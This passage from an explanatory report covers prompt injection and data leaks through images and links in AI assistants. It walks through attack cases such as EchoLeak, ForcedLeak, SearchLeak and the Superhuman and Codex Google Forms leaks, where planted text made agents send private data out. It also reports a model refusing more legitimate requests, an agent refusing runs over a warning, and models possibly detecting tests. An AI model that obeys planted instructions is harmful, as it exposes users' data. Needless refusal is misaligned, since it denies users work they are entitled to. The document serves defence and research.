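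For each attack that worked, the researchers generated a response that completed the user's request and ignored the hostile text. They trained the model on these responses and also used reinforcement learning. To test whether the training generalized to other tools, they kept some tools out of the training data.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a more automated version for the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker can test an attack in a simulator, which returns the Atlas agent's reasoning and actions, and then revise the text and try again before choosing a final attack. OpenAI trains the agent against the attacks that succeed. By December 2025, it had released an agent trained this way to all Atlas users.

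The attacker found ways to steer the agent through tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read reasoning that the company does not show to users. The announcement gives no success rates from before or after the training, so it is hard to tell how much the agent improved.

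The same loop could teach a model what can happen when its output is displayed, but the simulator would have to include the chat page and the requests its browser sends. If the simulator shows only the actions the agent chooses, the attacker earns no reward for a leak that happens when the page displays the output, and the agent does not learn to avoid such leaks.

### Results on prompt injection in general

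Shi and colleagues measured whether an attack could make Gemini send private data through an email or calendar function. They used three automated attack methods that adapted to the model being tested. The table gives the success rates against Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 when the private data was a passport number.

| Method of attack | Email function, included in training | Calendar function, left out of training |
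|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8%, then 53.6% | 100%, then 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2%, then 40.8% | 96.8%, then 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8%, then 4.2% | 98.6%, then 0% |

The success rate fell by an average of about 47 percentage points in both columns, but the training carried over less well to the unfamiliar function against the strongest attack method. That method's success rate nearly halved for email and barely fell for the calendar. This difference matters because attackers can choose whichever method works best.

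Shi and colleagues also ran an easier test, with 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the training. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had run only this test.

In the calendar test, a warning in the prompt helped more than the training did. The warning came after the untrusted text and told the model not to reveal private information. With it, the TAP attack succeeded in 10.8% of cases against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. The researchers caution that the warning may suit their simple test too well, and that real users sometimes want an assistant to share private information.

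These results do not measure leaks through displayed content. An attack counted as a success only if the model correctly called the function, so an answer that put the passport number in an image address would have counted as a failure. The researchers also tested the model without the other protections in Google's products.

Adaptive attackers have done even better against defences from academic research. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get around a model's own rules. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. One defence that relied on training had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but a search that adapted to it succeeded 96% of the time.

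Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected group of cases, the participants collectively defeated every defence, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. These results are good evidence that a defence should not be trusted just because it stopped a list of old attacks. The percentages do not predict what an ordinary criminal would achieve, because the study gave attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, detailed feedback.

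System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, contain more recent figures. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI updated its results for GPT-5.6 on 3 August 2026, using an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Attacks typed in by the user succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. When the hostile text was in material that the agent read, the average success rate was 3.77% against Sol and, for two other versions of the model, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These later tests are closer to how strangers steal data from a chat.

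Anthropic's results vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

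Digital Applied (2026) reports figures from the card for Claude Fable 5, published in June, in which adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The 0% for the older Opus 4.6 does not show that it resists attacks better than these two models, because the cards may have used different attacks. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, released with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

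Greater caution can make a model less helpful. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. In separate tests of cybersecurity-related coding requests, the newer model refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Results on rendered output

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to the leaks in chat products. It tests a research assistant, made by the chip company NVIDIA, that searches documents and the web and then writes a report. The researchers inserted hostile text directly into the search results instead of first getting a hostile page to appear there, so their figures describe what happens once the assistant has found one.

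The study covered 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each, and the researchers ran every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. In some scenarios, the attacks were meant to make the assistant add unrelated markdown images and links to its report. In one of these, a run scored 1 if the image and link addresses contained the user's details and 0.5 if the assistant added the images and links without those details. The assistant readily added unrelated links, though later editing steps removed some of the hostile content. Across all attacks through search results, the average score fell from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report.

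The researchers then changed the instructions for the last step to forbid unrelated links and text. In the few scenarios where they tried this, including markdown and phishing links, the average score fell by about half. At least one attack still fully succeeded in every scenario.

This was a test of a written rule, so it does not show what training could achieve. It scored the text of the report and did not record network requests. Another language model did much of the scoring. On a sample of 99 reports, its score matched a person's exactly 76.8% of the time and was within half a point 98% of the time. The results are good evidence that a model can put private details into markdown addresses when a stranger asks, and weaker evidence of how often it would do so in another product.

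### How much a low success rate is worth

OpenAI reports that most known attacks on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, which is consistent with these improvements. But one attack it describes worked in half of the tests, which shows that a particular attack can succeed far more often than average. OpenAI also limits what an agent can do if it is deceived. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it limits how much the worker can refund. For ChatGPT, one such limit is a check on outgoing addresses.

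Willison is more sceptical of defences that work most of the time. An article in *The Economist* argued that AI developers should learn from Victorian engineers, who built in extra strength because they could not be sure of the quality of their iron. In his response, Willison said he thinks this approach is wrong for security, where "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that work.

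The arithmetic supports this concern. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. The table also includes the two rates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
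|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.77% | 31.9% | 97.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists an attack once is likely to resist a similar one. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. The actual success rate was 78.6%, about what eight independent attempts would produce. Retrying still raised the success rate more than fourfold, so a figure for one attempt can badly understate the risk from repeated attempts.

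Attackers cannot always retry against the same person. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page gets an attempt only when a user's assistant reads it, and repeated attempts may attract attention. But the attacker can often reach many people. If 100,000 people's assistants read the page and 1% follow the instruction, about 1,000 people lose data, even though each person's risk is low.

Training is valuable by this measure, because reducing the success rate from 50% to 1% would prevent leaks for 49,000 of those 100,000 people. Willison's objection applies when a company promises that data cannot leak, or when an attacker has a valuable target and time to keep trying. A product that handles medical records, for example, needs a control that still works when the model makes a mistake. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, so the disagreement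 is mainly about how much a product should depend on the model.

### Whether training carries over to new interfaces

Interfaces keep changing, so what a model learns about one chat page is useful only if it carries over to others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) offers indirect evidence from experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

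This suggests that developers should explain to the model why private data must not reach strangers and what images and links do, instead of only showing it image addresses to avoid. The evidence is indirect because good values may be enough to resolve an ethical dilemma, but not to determine whether a chat page loads outside images.

*ClawsBench* (2026) shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. In simulated workplaces, GPT-5.4 refused 39 task runs in OpenClaw because of a warning that authentication was disabled. In another harness, Codex, it continued normally despite the same warning.

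In the same study, an agent explicitly identified a prompt injection in only one of 7,224 runs. The other agents that avoided an attack did so by accident, for instance because they never reached the hostile text. Some agents removed budget figures from an email but still sent it to an address the attacker had supplied. They considered the message's contents but not its recipient, and a careful model has to consider both when it writes an image URL.

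Good results in familiar tests are therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a new interface. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of alignment tests in general that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It adds that some findings suggest models can tell when they are being tested.

### A test of foresight

Researchers could ask a model to predict which requests an answer would cause. They could also give it the same task with different descriptions of the interface and see whether its answer changes. Suppose a user asks for directions and a map from home to a clinic. Some map services can draw a map from the places named in an image's URL. If the chat page loads such an image, the service learns that somebody at the user's home is probably going to the clinic. This example has no attacker, so a model cannot pass the test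 just by spotting a suspicious instruction.

| Description of the interface | What a model with foresight would do |
|---|---|
| Terminal that prints text | Offer the full map address, which the user can read and choose to open |
| Chat page that loads outside images | Leave the home address out of the image's address, or ask first |
| Chat page that loads outside images, with a dark background | The same as on the ordinary chat page |
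| No description | Allow for the possibility that the image will load |

Let *P*<sub>text</sub> be the share of answers with the home address in an image or map address when the interface only prints text, and *P*<sub>load</sub> the share when it loads images. One measure of foresight is

*F* = *P*<sub>text</sub> − *P*<sub>load</sub>

A model that always includes the home address and one that never does will both score zero, so the researchers should also report *P*<sub>load</sub>, which measures the danger to users. A model that never includes the address is safe in this test, but it may be refusing to draw maps without understanding why.

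The test would need many runs, because a model that leaks nothing in 300 independent runs could still have a true leak rate as high as about 1%. As in the prediction test, researchers should display each answer in the real interface and read the network log. A second version could add hostile text to one of the sources, to test whether the model still takes the interface into account when an attacker is trying to steer it.

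They could test whether training carries over by training a model on ordinary images and links, then testing it on diagrams or interactive previews. The network log could also supply *d*, the term missing from the penalised objective, as a count of the private details that reach outside hosts during training, even though the model itself never sees those requests. The model might learn to write the details in a form that the counter does not detect, so the final test should use a different counter and interfaces absent from the training.

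## Limiting which sites displayed content may contact

Developers can also limit where the interface sends requests, so that protecting a user's data does not depend on the model refusing to leak it. A website can give the browser a list of hosts that its pages may load images from, and a product can remove outside images and links from an answer before displaying it. Both methods follow rules that stay the same whatever text the model has read. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers got data out of products from Microsoft, Salesforce and Superhuman that used such rules, each time through a host that the rules permitted.

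### How a browser applies the list

When a browser opens a chat page, the website's server sends some instructions along with the page, called headers. A Content Security Policy is one of these headers. It has separate rules for images, scripts and other types of content, and Microsoft used one to fix Bing Chat in 2023. A chat product might send this rule for images:

`img-src 'self' images.example.com`

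In the rule, "self" means the page's own host, and the rest names one other host. The browser compares an image's address with the rule before loading the image.

| Image in the answer | What the browser does |
|---|---|
| From the page's own host | Loads it |
| From the listed host | Loads it |
| From the listed host, with the user's name in the query | Loads it, and the host receives the name |
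| From any other host, with or without the name | Sends nothing |

A rule can name a folder on a host as well as the host itself, but the browser ignores the query when it makes the comparison. The policy therefore controls who receives a request and not what the request contains. Let *L* be the set of listed hosts, and let *K*(*h*) be everyone who can learn the contents of an address sent to host *h*. The policy keeps data in images from an attacker only if

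attacker ∉ *K*(*h*) for every *h* in *L*

The browser enforces the list of allowed hosts but has no information about who can read what each host receives. The developer has to work that out, and the answer can change after the list is written.

A wildcard entry, which starts with an asterisk, covers every host under a domain. This is convenient for a large company with many servers, but the entry may also cover services that the developer has never heard of or that another team adds later.

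### Removing images and links before display

A filter checks the answer itself for unwanted content. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes one, a markdown sanitizer, for the Gemini app and for Gemini in Workspace, the company's office programs. The sanitizer stops images with outside addresses from being displayed.

Google's rule for images depends only on whether the address is external, but it treats links differently because an assistant that never linked to the web would be much less useful. Gemini checks links with Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces unsafe ones with the words "suspicious link removed". Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* points out that this works only if Safe Browsing has already recognised the link as malicious. Users still have to judge unfamiliar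 links for themselves.

The security company Tenable tested Gemini and found that its filters restricted images, sent links through a Google address and cut suspicious answers short. Tenable's researchers therefore looked for a way to send data out without relying on displayed content, and found one in Gemini's browsing tool. According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, the protections for markdown and images did not cover this tool, which could send a user's saved information and location to an outside server without the user's approval. Google has since acted to prevent this.

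A filter may also be missing from a related product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes GeminiJack, a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, which companies use to search their own documents. Instructions hidden in a shared document could make Gemini Enterprise put company data in the address of an outside image, without the employee clicking anything. Noma Security reported the flaw in June 2025, and Google resolved it by November, according to SC Media.

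That June, Google had also written that its sanitizer made a recent image leak in a Microsoft product "not applicable to Gemini". Google was referring to the Gemini app and Workspace, so GeminiJack does not contradict the statement, but a customer could easily have assumed that Google meant everything called Gemini. Google did not publish details of its GeminiJack fix, so outsiders cannot tell whether it added the same sanitizer to Gemini Enterprise.

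### A listed domain that had lapsed

ForcedLeak, a vulnerability that Noma Security disclosed in September 2025, affected Agentforce, an AI agent in Salesforce's customer management software. Many companies that use Salesforce have a public web form for sales enquiries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* explains that an attacker could put instructions in this form, and Salesforce would store them as customer data. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent also followed the attacker's instructions, and its answer included an image whose address contained other customers' details.

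Salesforce had a Content Security Policy that should have stopped the browser from requesting this image, but its list of allowed domains included one whose registration had expired. The researchers bought the domain for $5, according to the security news site BeyondMachines, and the customer details arrived at their server. The browser had applied the list correctly, but it compares only domain names and does not check who owns them. As with Hardy's compiler, the entry was presumably safe when added and became dangerous because of a change elsewhere.

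Noma reported the flaw on 28 July, and Salesforce fixed it on 8 September. The company recovered the expired domain, which closed this route. It also introduced a second list, for the addresses to which the agent may send output, according to the news site Salesforce Ben. This list blocks untrusted addresses even if the browser's policy is too permissive. But it needs the same upkeep, and would have failed in the same way if Salesforce had copied the expired domain into it.

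The Hacker News (2025) reports that Aim Labs, the group that found the Microsoft leak, considers ForcedLeak a variant of it. Both used an image to send the data, but the two lists of allowed sites need different fixes. A company can guard against lapsed domains by removing entries it no longer needs and tracking when the others expire. Those precautions don't help when a listed site has a reputable owner but its ordinary features can be used to leak data.

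### A listed site that kept what it received

Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant, allowed displayed content to load images from Google Docs, a reasonable choice for an app whose users often share documents. The same host also runs Google Forms, where anyone can create a form that accepts answers through a web address. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that a planted email could make the assistant put private emails into such an address and write it as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form, and the attacker could read the emails in the responses.

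Google owned the host throughout, and no one had broken into it. But the set *K* was much larger than the host's name suggested, because it included everyone who had made a form. A narrower entry that named only the folders Superhuman needed might have excluded the forms.

In the demonstration, the user asked for a summary of emails from the last hour and did not have to open the hostile email. PromptArmor extracted the full text of several emails in one answer, and parts of more than 40 emails in another test.

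PromptArmor sent its report to Superhuman on the night of Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released a first patch on Tuesday. It finished fixing related flaws in other parts of its products on 11 January, and PromptArmor published the case the next day.

On 21 April 2026, PromptArmor told OpenAI, a larger company, about a similar leak in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. It reported that an image in a Codex answer could submit a user's emails to an outsider's Google form. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* states that OpenAI has fixed this. The Superhuman case had been public for three months when PromptArmor reported the Codex leak, so publicity about one product does not ensure that other companies check theirs for the same weakness.

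Willison has collected similar cases in which agents' tools were restricted to a list of permitted sites, but a site on the list stored data for anyone with an account. Many useful websites exist to store what people send them, and in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison calls the search for domains that cannot leak data "a tricky proposition".

### A listed service that fetched other addresses

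The best documented failure is EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email from outside an organisation could make Copilot send out private data when the recipient later asked it an ordinary question. The recipient did not have to open the email or click on anything. Copilot could leak whatever was in its context, including the chat history and any documents it had found.

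Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the attack got past four protections.

| Protection | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | To keep planted instructions from reaching the model | The email read like a request to a person |
| Filter | To remove outside links and images from the answer | It did not recognise a less common markdown notation |
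| Content Security Policy | To stop the browser from contacting unlisted hosts | A listed service fetched outside addresses |
| Source references | To show the user which documents the answer drew on | Copilot omitted the email when told to |

After an image got past the filter, the policy still stopped the browser from loading it from the researchers' server, so they had to look for a permitted host that would pass the request on. The list of permitted hosts that Ravia published has 29 different entries, 11 of them wildcards, and Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls it "pretty wide". The researchers first found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside address, but only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams service without this condition.

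Willison describes the Teams address as an open redirect, which sends a browser on to another site. Ravia says Microsoft's server made the second request itself, which explains why the policy failed. A browser checks its list of allowed sites again when a site redirects it, so it would have blocked a redirect to the attacker's host, but it cannot check a request that one server makes to another.

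Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high) (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). According to both records, an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network with no special access and no action by the user. The scores measure how serious an attack could be and don't reflect how many people were harmed.

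Microsoft began fixing the flaw in April 2025 and finished in May, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). It made the change on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack beforehand. Aim Security disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

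After the disclosure, Microsoft began removing embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content, according to Reddy and Gujral. It also reportedly let organisations keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. That option addresses the attack before the hostile text reaches the model, but Copilot then cannot use information from customers and suppliers.

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a weaponised prompt injection stealing data from an AI system in public use. These claims are too broad. Rehberger had shown in 2023 that Bing Chat could leak data without a click, and nobody is known to have used EchoLeak outside a test. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either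 required the user to direct the chatbot to a hostile source or were severely limited in what they could leak. EchoLeak needed only an email in the inbox. Willison's view that EchoLeak is an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products fits the evidence better.

A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis used another service to get past the same product's list of permitted sites. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that Microsoft 365 Copilot's search page accepted a question as part of its web address and could treat the text as instructions. If a user clicked a prepared link to this genuine Microsoft page, Copilot searched the user's mailbox and put what it found in an image address. The list allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's servers then contacted the attacker's address through a feature for analysing pictures.

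SearchLeak required one click on a link to a real Microsoft site, which a cautious user might well trust. The attack could leak an email's subject line, which sometimes contains a login code. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* found no reports of active exploitation.

The entry for Bing was already in the list that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft may have had good reasons to keep it, but anyone looking for services like the one in Teams could have examined it then. In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) listed "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences. A fixed rule of this kind is predictable, but it leaves other methods open until somebody finds them. Taler recommends checking every listed domain for features that fetch addresses a user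 supplies. This is better than closing each route after a report, although a wildcard makes the check long and new features mean repeating it.

### When the filter and the display disagree

In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the image reached the browser because a filter had failed first. The two filters failed for different reasons.

Markdown allows several notations for the same link or image. Copilot's filter removed outside addresses in the usual notation, but the software that displayed the answer also understood others. For a text *s*, let *F*(*s*) be the set of addresses the filter finds and *D*(*s*) the set the display will use. The addresses that escape the filter are

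*D*(*s*) \ *F*(*s*)

which means everything in *D*(*s*) that is not in *F*(*s*). The filter is complete only if this set is empty for every text the model can write. Adding the missing notation to the filter helps, but the developers then have to find every other difference themselves. It is safer to let the display software interpret the markdown first and then filter the result, because both steps then use the same interpretation.

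In SearchLeak, Microsoft's filter failed because it ran too late. Most chat products show an answer piece by piece, as the model writes it. The filter made risky HTML harmless by displaying it as source text, but only once the answer was finished. Until then, the browser requested any image as soon as it appeared, so the data had already left by the time the filter changed the page. Taler calls this a textbook race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

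A test that examines only the finished answer would have missed this flaw, because the finished answer was safe. Testers would have had to record the browser's requests while the model was still writing. The remedy is to filter each piece before displaying it, as Taler recommends. The interface may then have to hold back an unfinished image address for a moment, a minor inconvenience for most users.

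A tight list of allowed sites would have stopped both attacks despite the faulty filters. Taler stresses that each weakness in SearchLeak was necessary for the attack, and Ravia's first attempts with images failed because of the policy. A filter and a policy are therefore useful together, since the filter examines the text and the policy examines the request. But they protect less than two defenses should if the same company overlooks the same kind of mistake in both.

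### What companies count as a flaw

Companies disagree on whether a leak through displayed content is a security flaw, even when they accept that it can happen. Microsoft rated EchoLeak and SearchLeak critical. But in November 2025, it closed a Checkmarx report about images in Copilot Chat without fixing the behaviour, which it said was not a vulnerability. It said the demonstration needed several unusual actions by the user, did not work reliably everywhere and triggered warnings. Microsoft also assumes that people at work review and trust the code they choose to run. It did pass the report to its engineers to see whether they could make the behaviour clearer to users.

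These reasons have some merit, because an attack that needs several unusual steps is less dangerous than one that needs only an email. The assumption about trust is weaker, because a user may have reviewed the code and still not expect that displaying an answer about an online article will contact a stranger's server. Checkmarx says that vendors generally leave this risk to the user, who can manage it only if somebody explains it.

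In October 2025, Google closed a Checkmarx report about links in Gemini's answers after four days as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", explaining that the risk was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Checkmarx found this acceptable but wanted Google to warn users. Any product that shows links to the open web has some of this risk, so Google could hardly remove it completely without removing the links.

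Google's reply also shows why the label matters. When its security team files a vulnerability, the product team has to follow procedures for monitoring and escalation. The product team has no such obligation for a report without that label, even if the engineers agree that the behaviour is undesirable.

Google had already called image leaks in its programming tool Antigravity both intended behaviour and a known issue. *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) describes another researcher's report, about planted text that triggered the tool's functions. Google replied that this was expected or already known, and that its reward programme didn't cover it. It cited the image leaks as the known issue, but the researcher considered them a somewhat different problem.

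Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* notes that Google began publishing these issues only after researchers started reporting them. Rehberger guessed that the security team had been unprepared for the launch. Publishing a known issue helps customers more than privately rejecting a report, because they can decide whether to use the product with sensitive code. But once an issue is published, researchers who find it again receive no reward, so they have less reason to look for variations that a fix might miss.

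### How much a site list guarantees

A correct policy guarantees that the browser will not request an image on that page from an unlisted host, whatever the model writes. No published training method can guarantee as much. The list of allowed hosts in the Silent Egress experiment stopped every attempt, but a real attacker looks for a destination on the list.

Each entry on the list of allowed sites may offer a route to an attacker, so a longer list is riskier. Suppose, for illustration, that each entry independently has a 2% chance of offering such a route. A list with four entries, as Bing Chat had in 2023, would then have about an 8% chance of containing at least one, and a list with 29 entries would have about a 44% chance. The real risk per entry is unknown, but it is surely higher for a wildcard that covers customers' own sites than for a single server that holds only icons.

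The guarantee also covers only what the page itself loads. A rule for images does not stop a user from clicking a link, and it does not apply to a server that fetches a link preview or to a tool the agent uses. Superhuman's list covered its email page, but the assistant's web search could open any address, and PromptArmor showed that the search could also send out the contents of emails. A related product, Superhuman Go, loaded images directly from the researchers' site. Superhuman fixed both flaws along with the first.

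The safest list contains only hosts that the company controls and that only deliver stored pictures. An attacker could still make the browser send private data to such a host, but only the company could read it in the host's log. With this list, users would see no pictures from the rest of the web. A company that wants to show those pictures cannot list every suitable host in advance, so it has to allow or block each exact address instead.

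## Checking addresses, asking the user and switching features off

A company can check an exact address without trusting the site it belongs to. OpenAI loads an address automatically only if it was already public, and Anthropic lets its fetch tool open only addresses that the model did not make up. Both rules still let a little data leak, but the amount has a simple upper limit. Developers who need more protection can track private data through the whole system, ask the user for approval or turn features off.

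### Addresses that were already public

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the rule for ChatGPT and its agents. If an address has appeared on the public web independently of any conversation, it is unlikely to contain a user's private data. OpenAI therefore records the addresses found by a crawler, a program that explores public pages as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data.

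Before ChatGPT automatically loads a page or an image, it looks for the exact address in this record. If the address is there, the page or image loads without asking the user. If it is missing, ChatGPT treats the address as unverified and either has the agent try a different website or shows the user a warning and opens the address only if the user agrees.

Suppose a user asks about a painting, and the answer includes a picture from a museum's website. The picture loads because the crawler has seen its address. If hostile text makes the model add the user's passport number to that address, the crawler has not seen the new address, so ChatGPT does not load it automatically. A list of permitted sites that included the museum would have allowed this request.

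The crawler must work independently of users' chats. If OpenAI also collected addresses from those chats, an address containing a private detail could enter the record and count as public.

The rule also stops some harmless requests. The crawler may not have reached a page that someone published a few minutes ago, and it has probably never encountered the address of a map drawn for one user. In the earlier example of a map from home to a clinic, the user would probably get a warning, which would be useful even if no attacker were involved.

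In 2023, Rehberger guessed that ChatGPT might look up image addresses in Bing's index. According to Embrace The Red, it uses OpenAI's own index instead. Rehberger also believes that if the user types in an address, ChatGPT treats it as safe for the rest of the chat, which makes sense because the user chose it.

OpenAI promises only that an agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. A public page can still contain false information or hostile instructions. Its host still learns when a request arrived and where it came from, as Permiso demonstrated with images from a summarised page.

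### Addresses from the user or a search

Anthropic's rule depends on how an address entered the conversation. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes the tool that Claude uses to read web pages and PDF files. Claude can open an address from a user's message, a search result or certain other tools that the developer runs. The tool rejects addresses that Claude writes itself or gets from code it has run, as well as any address longer than 250 characters.

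Software outside the model enforces the rule, so even if hostile text leads Claude to put a private detail in an address, the tool will not open that address.

The rule originally also allowed Claude to fetch addresses found in pages it had already fetched. Willison pointed out in 2025 that this was looser than allowing only addresses from the user. A stranger may have written the page and chosen its links. Willison (2026) reported in July that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had found a leak through these links and that Anthropic had closed it. The fetch tool in Claude's chat can no longer follow links in the pages it has fetched.

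This makes Claude a little less useful. If a news article links to a court ruling, Claude cannot open the ruling unless a search returns it or the user pastes in its address.

The change may not protect everyone who builds on Claude. In August 2026, Anthropic's developer documentation still listed earlier fetch results as a permitted source. Either the documentation was out of date or the stricter rule applied only to Claude's own chat, so developers should check which version they have.

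| Address | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's rule in Claude's chat since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by the user | Opens, as Rehberger understands it | Opens |
| Returned by a search | Opens if the crawler has seen it | Opens |
| Linked from a page the model has read | Opens if the crawler has seen it | Refused, unless it also came from the user or a search |
| Written by the model, with a private detail | Does not open automatically | Refused |

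### How much can still leak

Under both rules, the model can still choose which permitted address to open, and a choice conveys information. If there are *N* permitted addresses, the choice of one conveys at most

log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits

where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The formula leaves out anything a host might infer from the time of a request.

With 1,024 permitted addresses, one request can convey at most 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. A free-form address of 2,000 characters, each drawn from 64 symbols, can carry 2,000 × 6 = 12,000 bits, which is 1,200 times as much.

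One choice among 1,024 addresses can convey at most 10 bits. That is too few for a random nine-digit passport number, which takes about 30 bits, but enough to reveal whether someone is pregnant, which takes one. Limiting the choice of addresses therefore protects long secrets, such as documents and passwords, better than short answers to sensitive questions.

The limit applies to each request, so a developer can reduce the total by allowing fewer requests. Anthropic lets developers set a maximum number of fetches but sets none by default. Rehberger suggested that OpenAI could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, or stop an agent from visiting the same address twice in one session. He had not tested whether ChatGPT already did either.

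A few bits can still get out, as with Lampson's restricted bill, and both companies accept that some risk remains. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI acknowledges the remaining leakage in a technical paper about its rule. Rehberger agrees that the problem is not solved, but calls the rule "a significant improvement". Anthropic warns of a "residual risk" and advises developers to use its fetch tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data.

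### Features that do not use the check

Rehberger's main practical worry is that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the address check or use it in what they build. Even a good check protects only the features that use it. OpenAI had this problem in 2023, when its iPhone app lacked the company's first check.

The Codex leak that PromptArmor reported in April 2026 suggests the problem continued. The image's address contained a user's emails, so the crawler could hardly have seen that address before. OpenAI had published its rule almost three months earlier but apparently had not yet applied it to images in Codex.

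Anthropic's rule covers only one tool, not the images or links in Claude's answers, so the interface needs its own protection for those. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar gap in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork had to be able to contact Anthropic's servers, and a malicious file could make it upload a user's documents to a stranger's account there.

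Anthropic fixed this with a program that inspects each request to its servers and allows only those with the login token for the current session. This check depends on whose account will receive the data and, like the two address rules, does not rely on the host's reputation.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control can cover more of a product because it starts with the private data and tracks it to every point where it could leave. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps. Software first labels each piece of data an agent reads, recording in one label whether the source is trusted and in another who may read the data. It then passes the labels on to anything the agent produces from that data. Before each action, a program called a policy engine compares the labels with fixed rules and allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

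In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has written to ask about them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. Once the agent has read both, its reply may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

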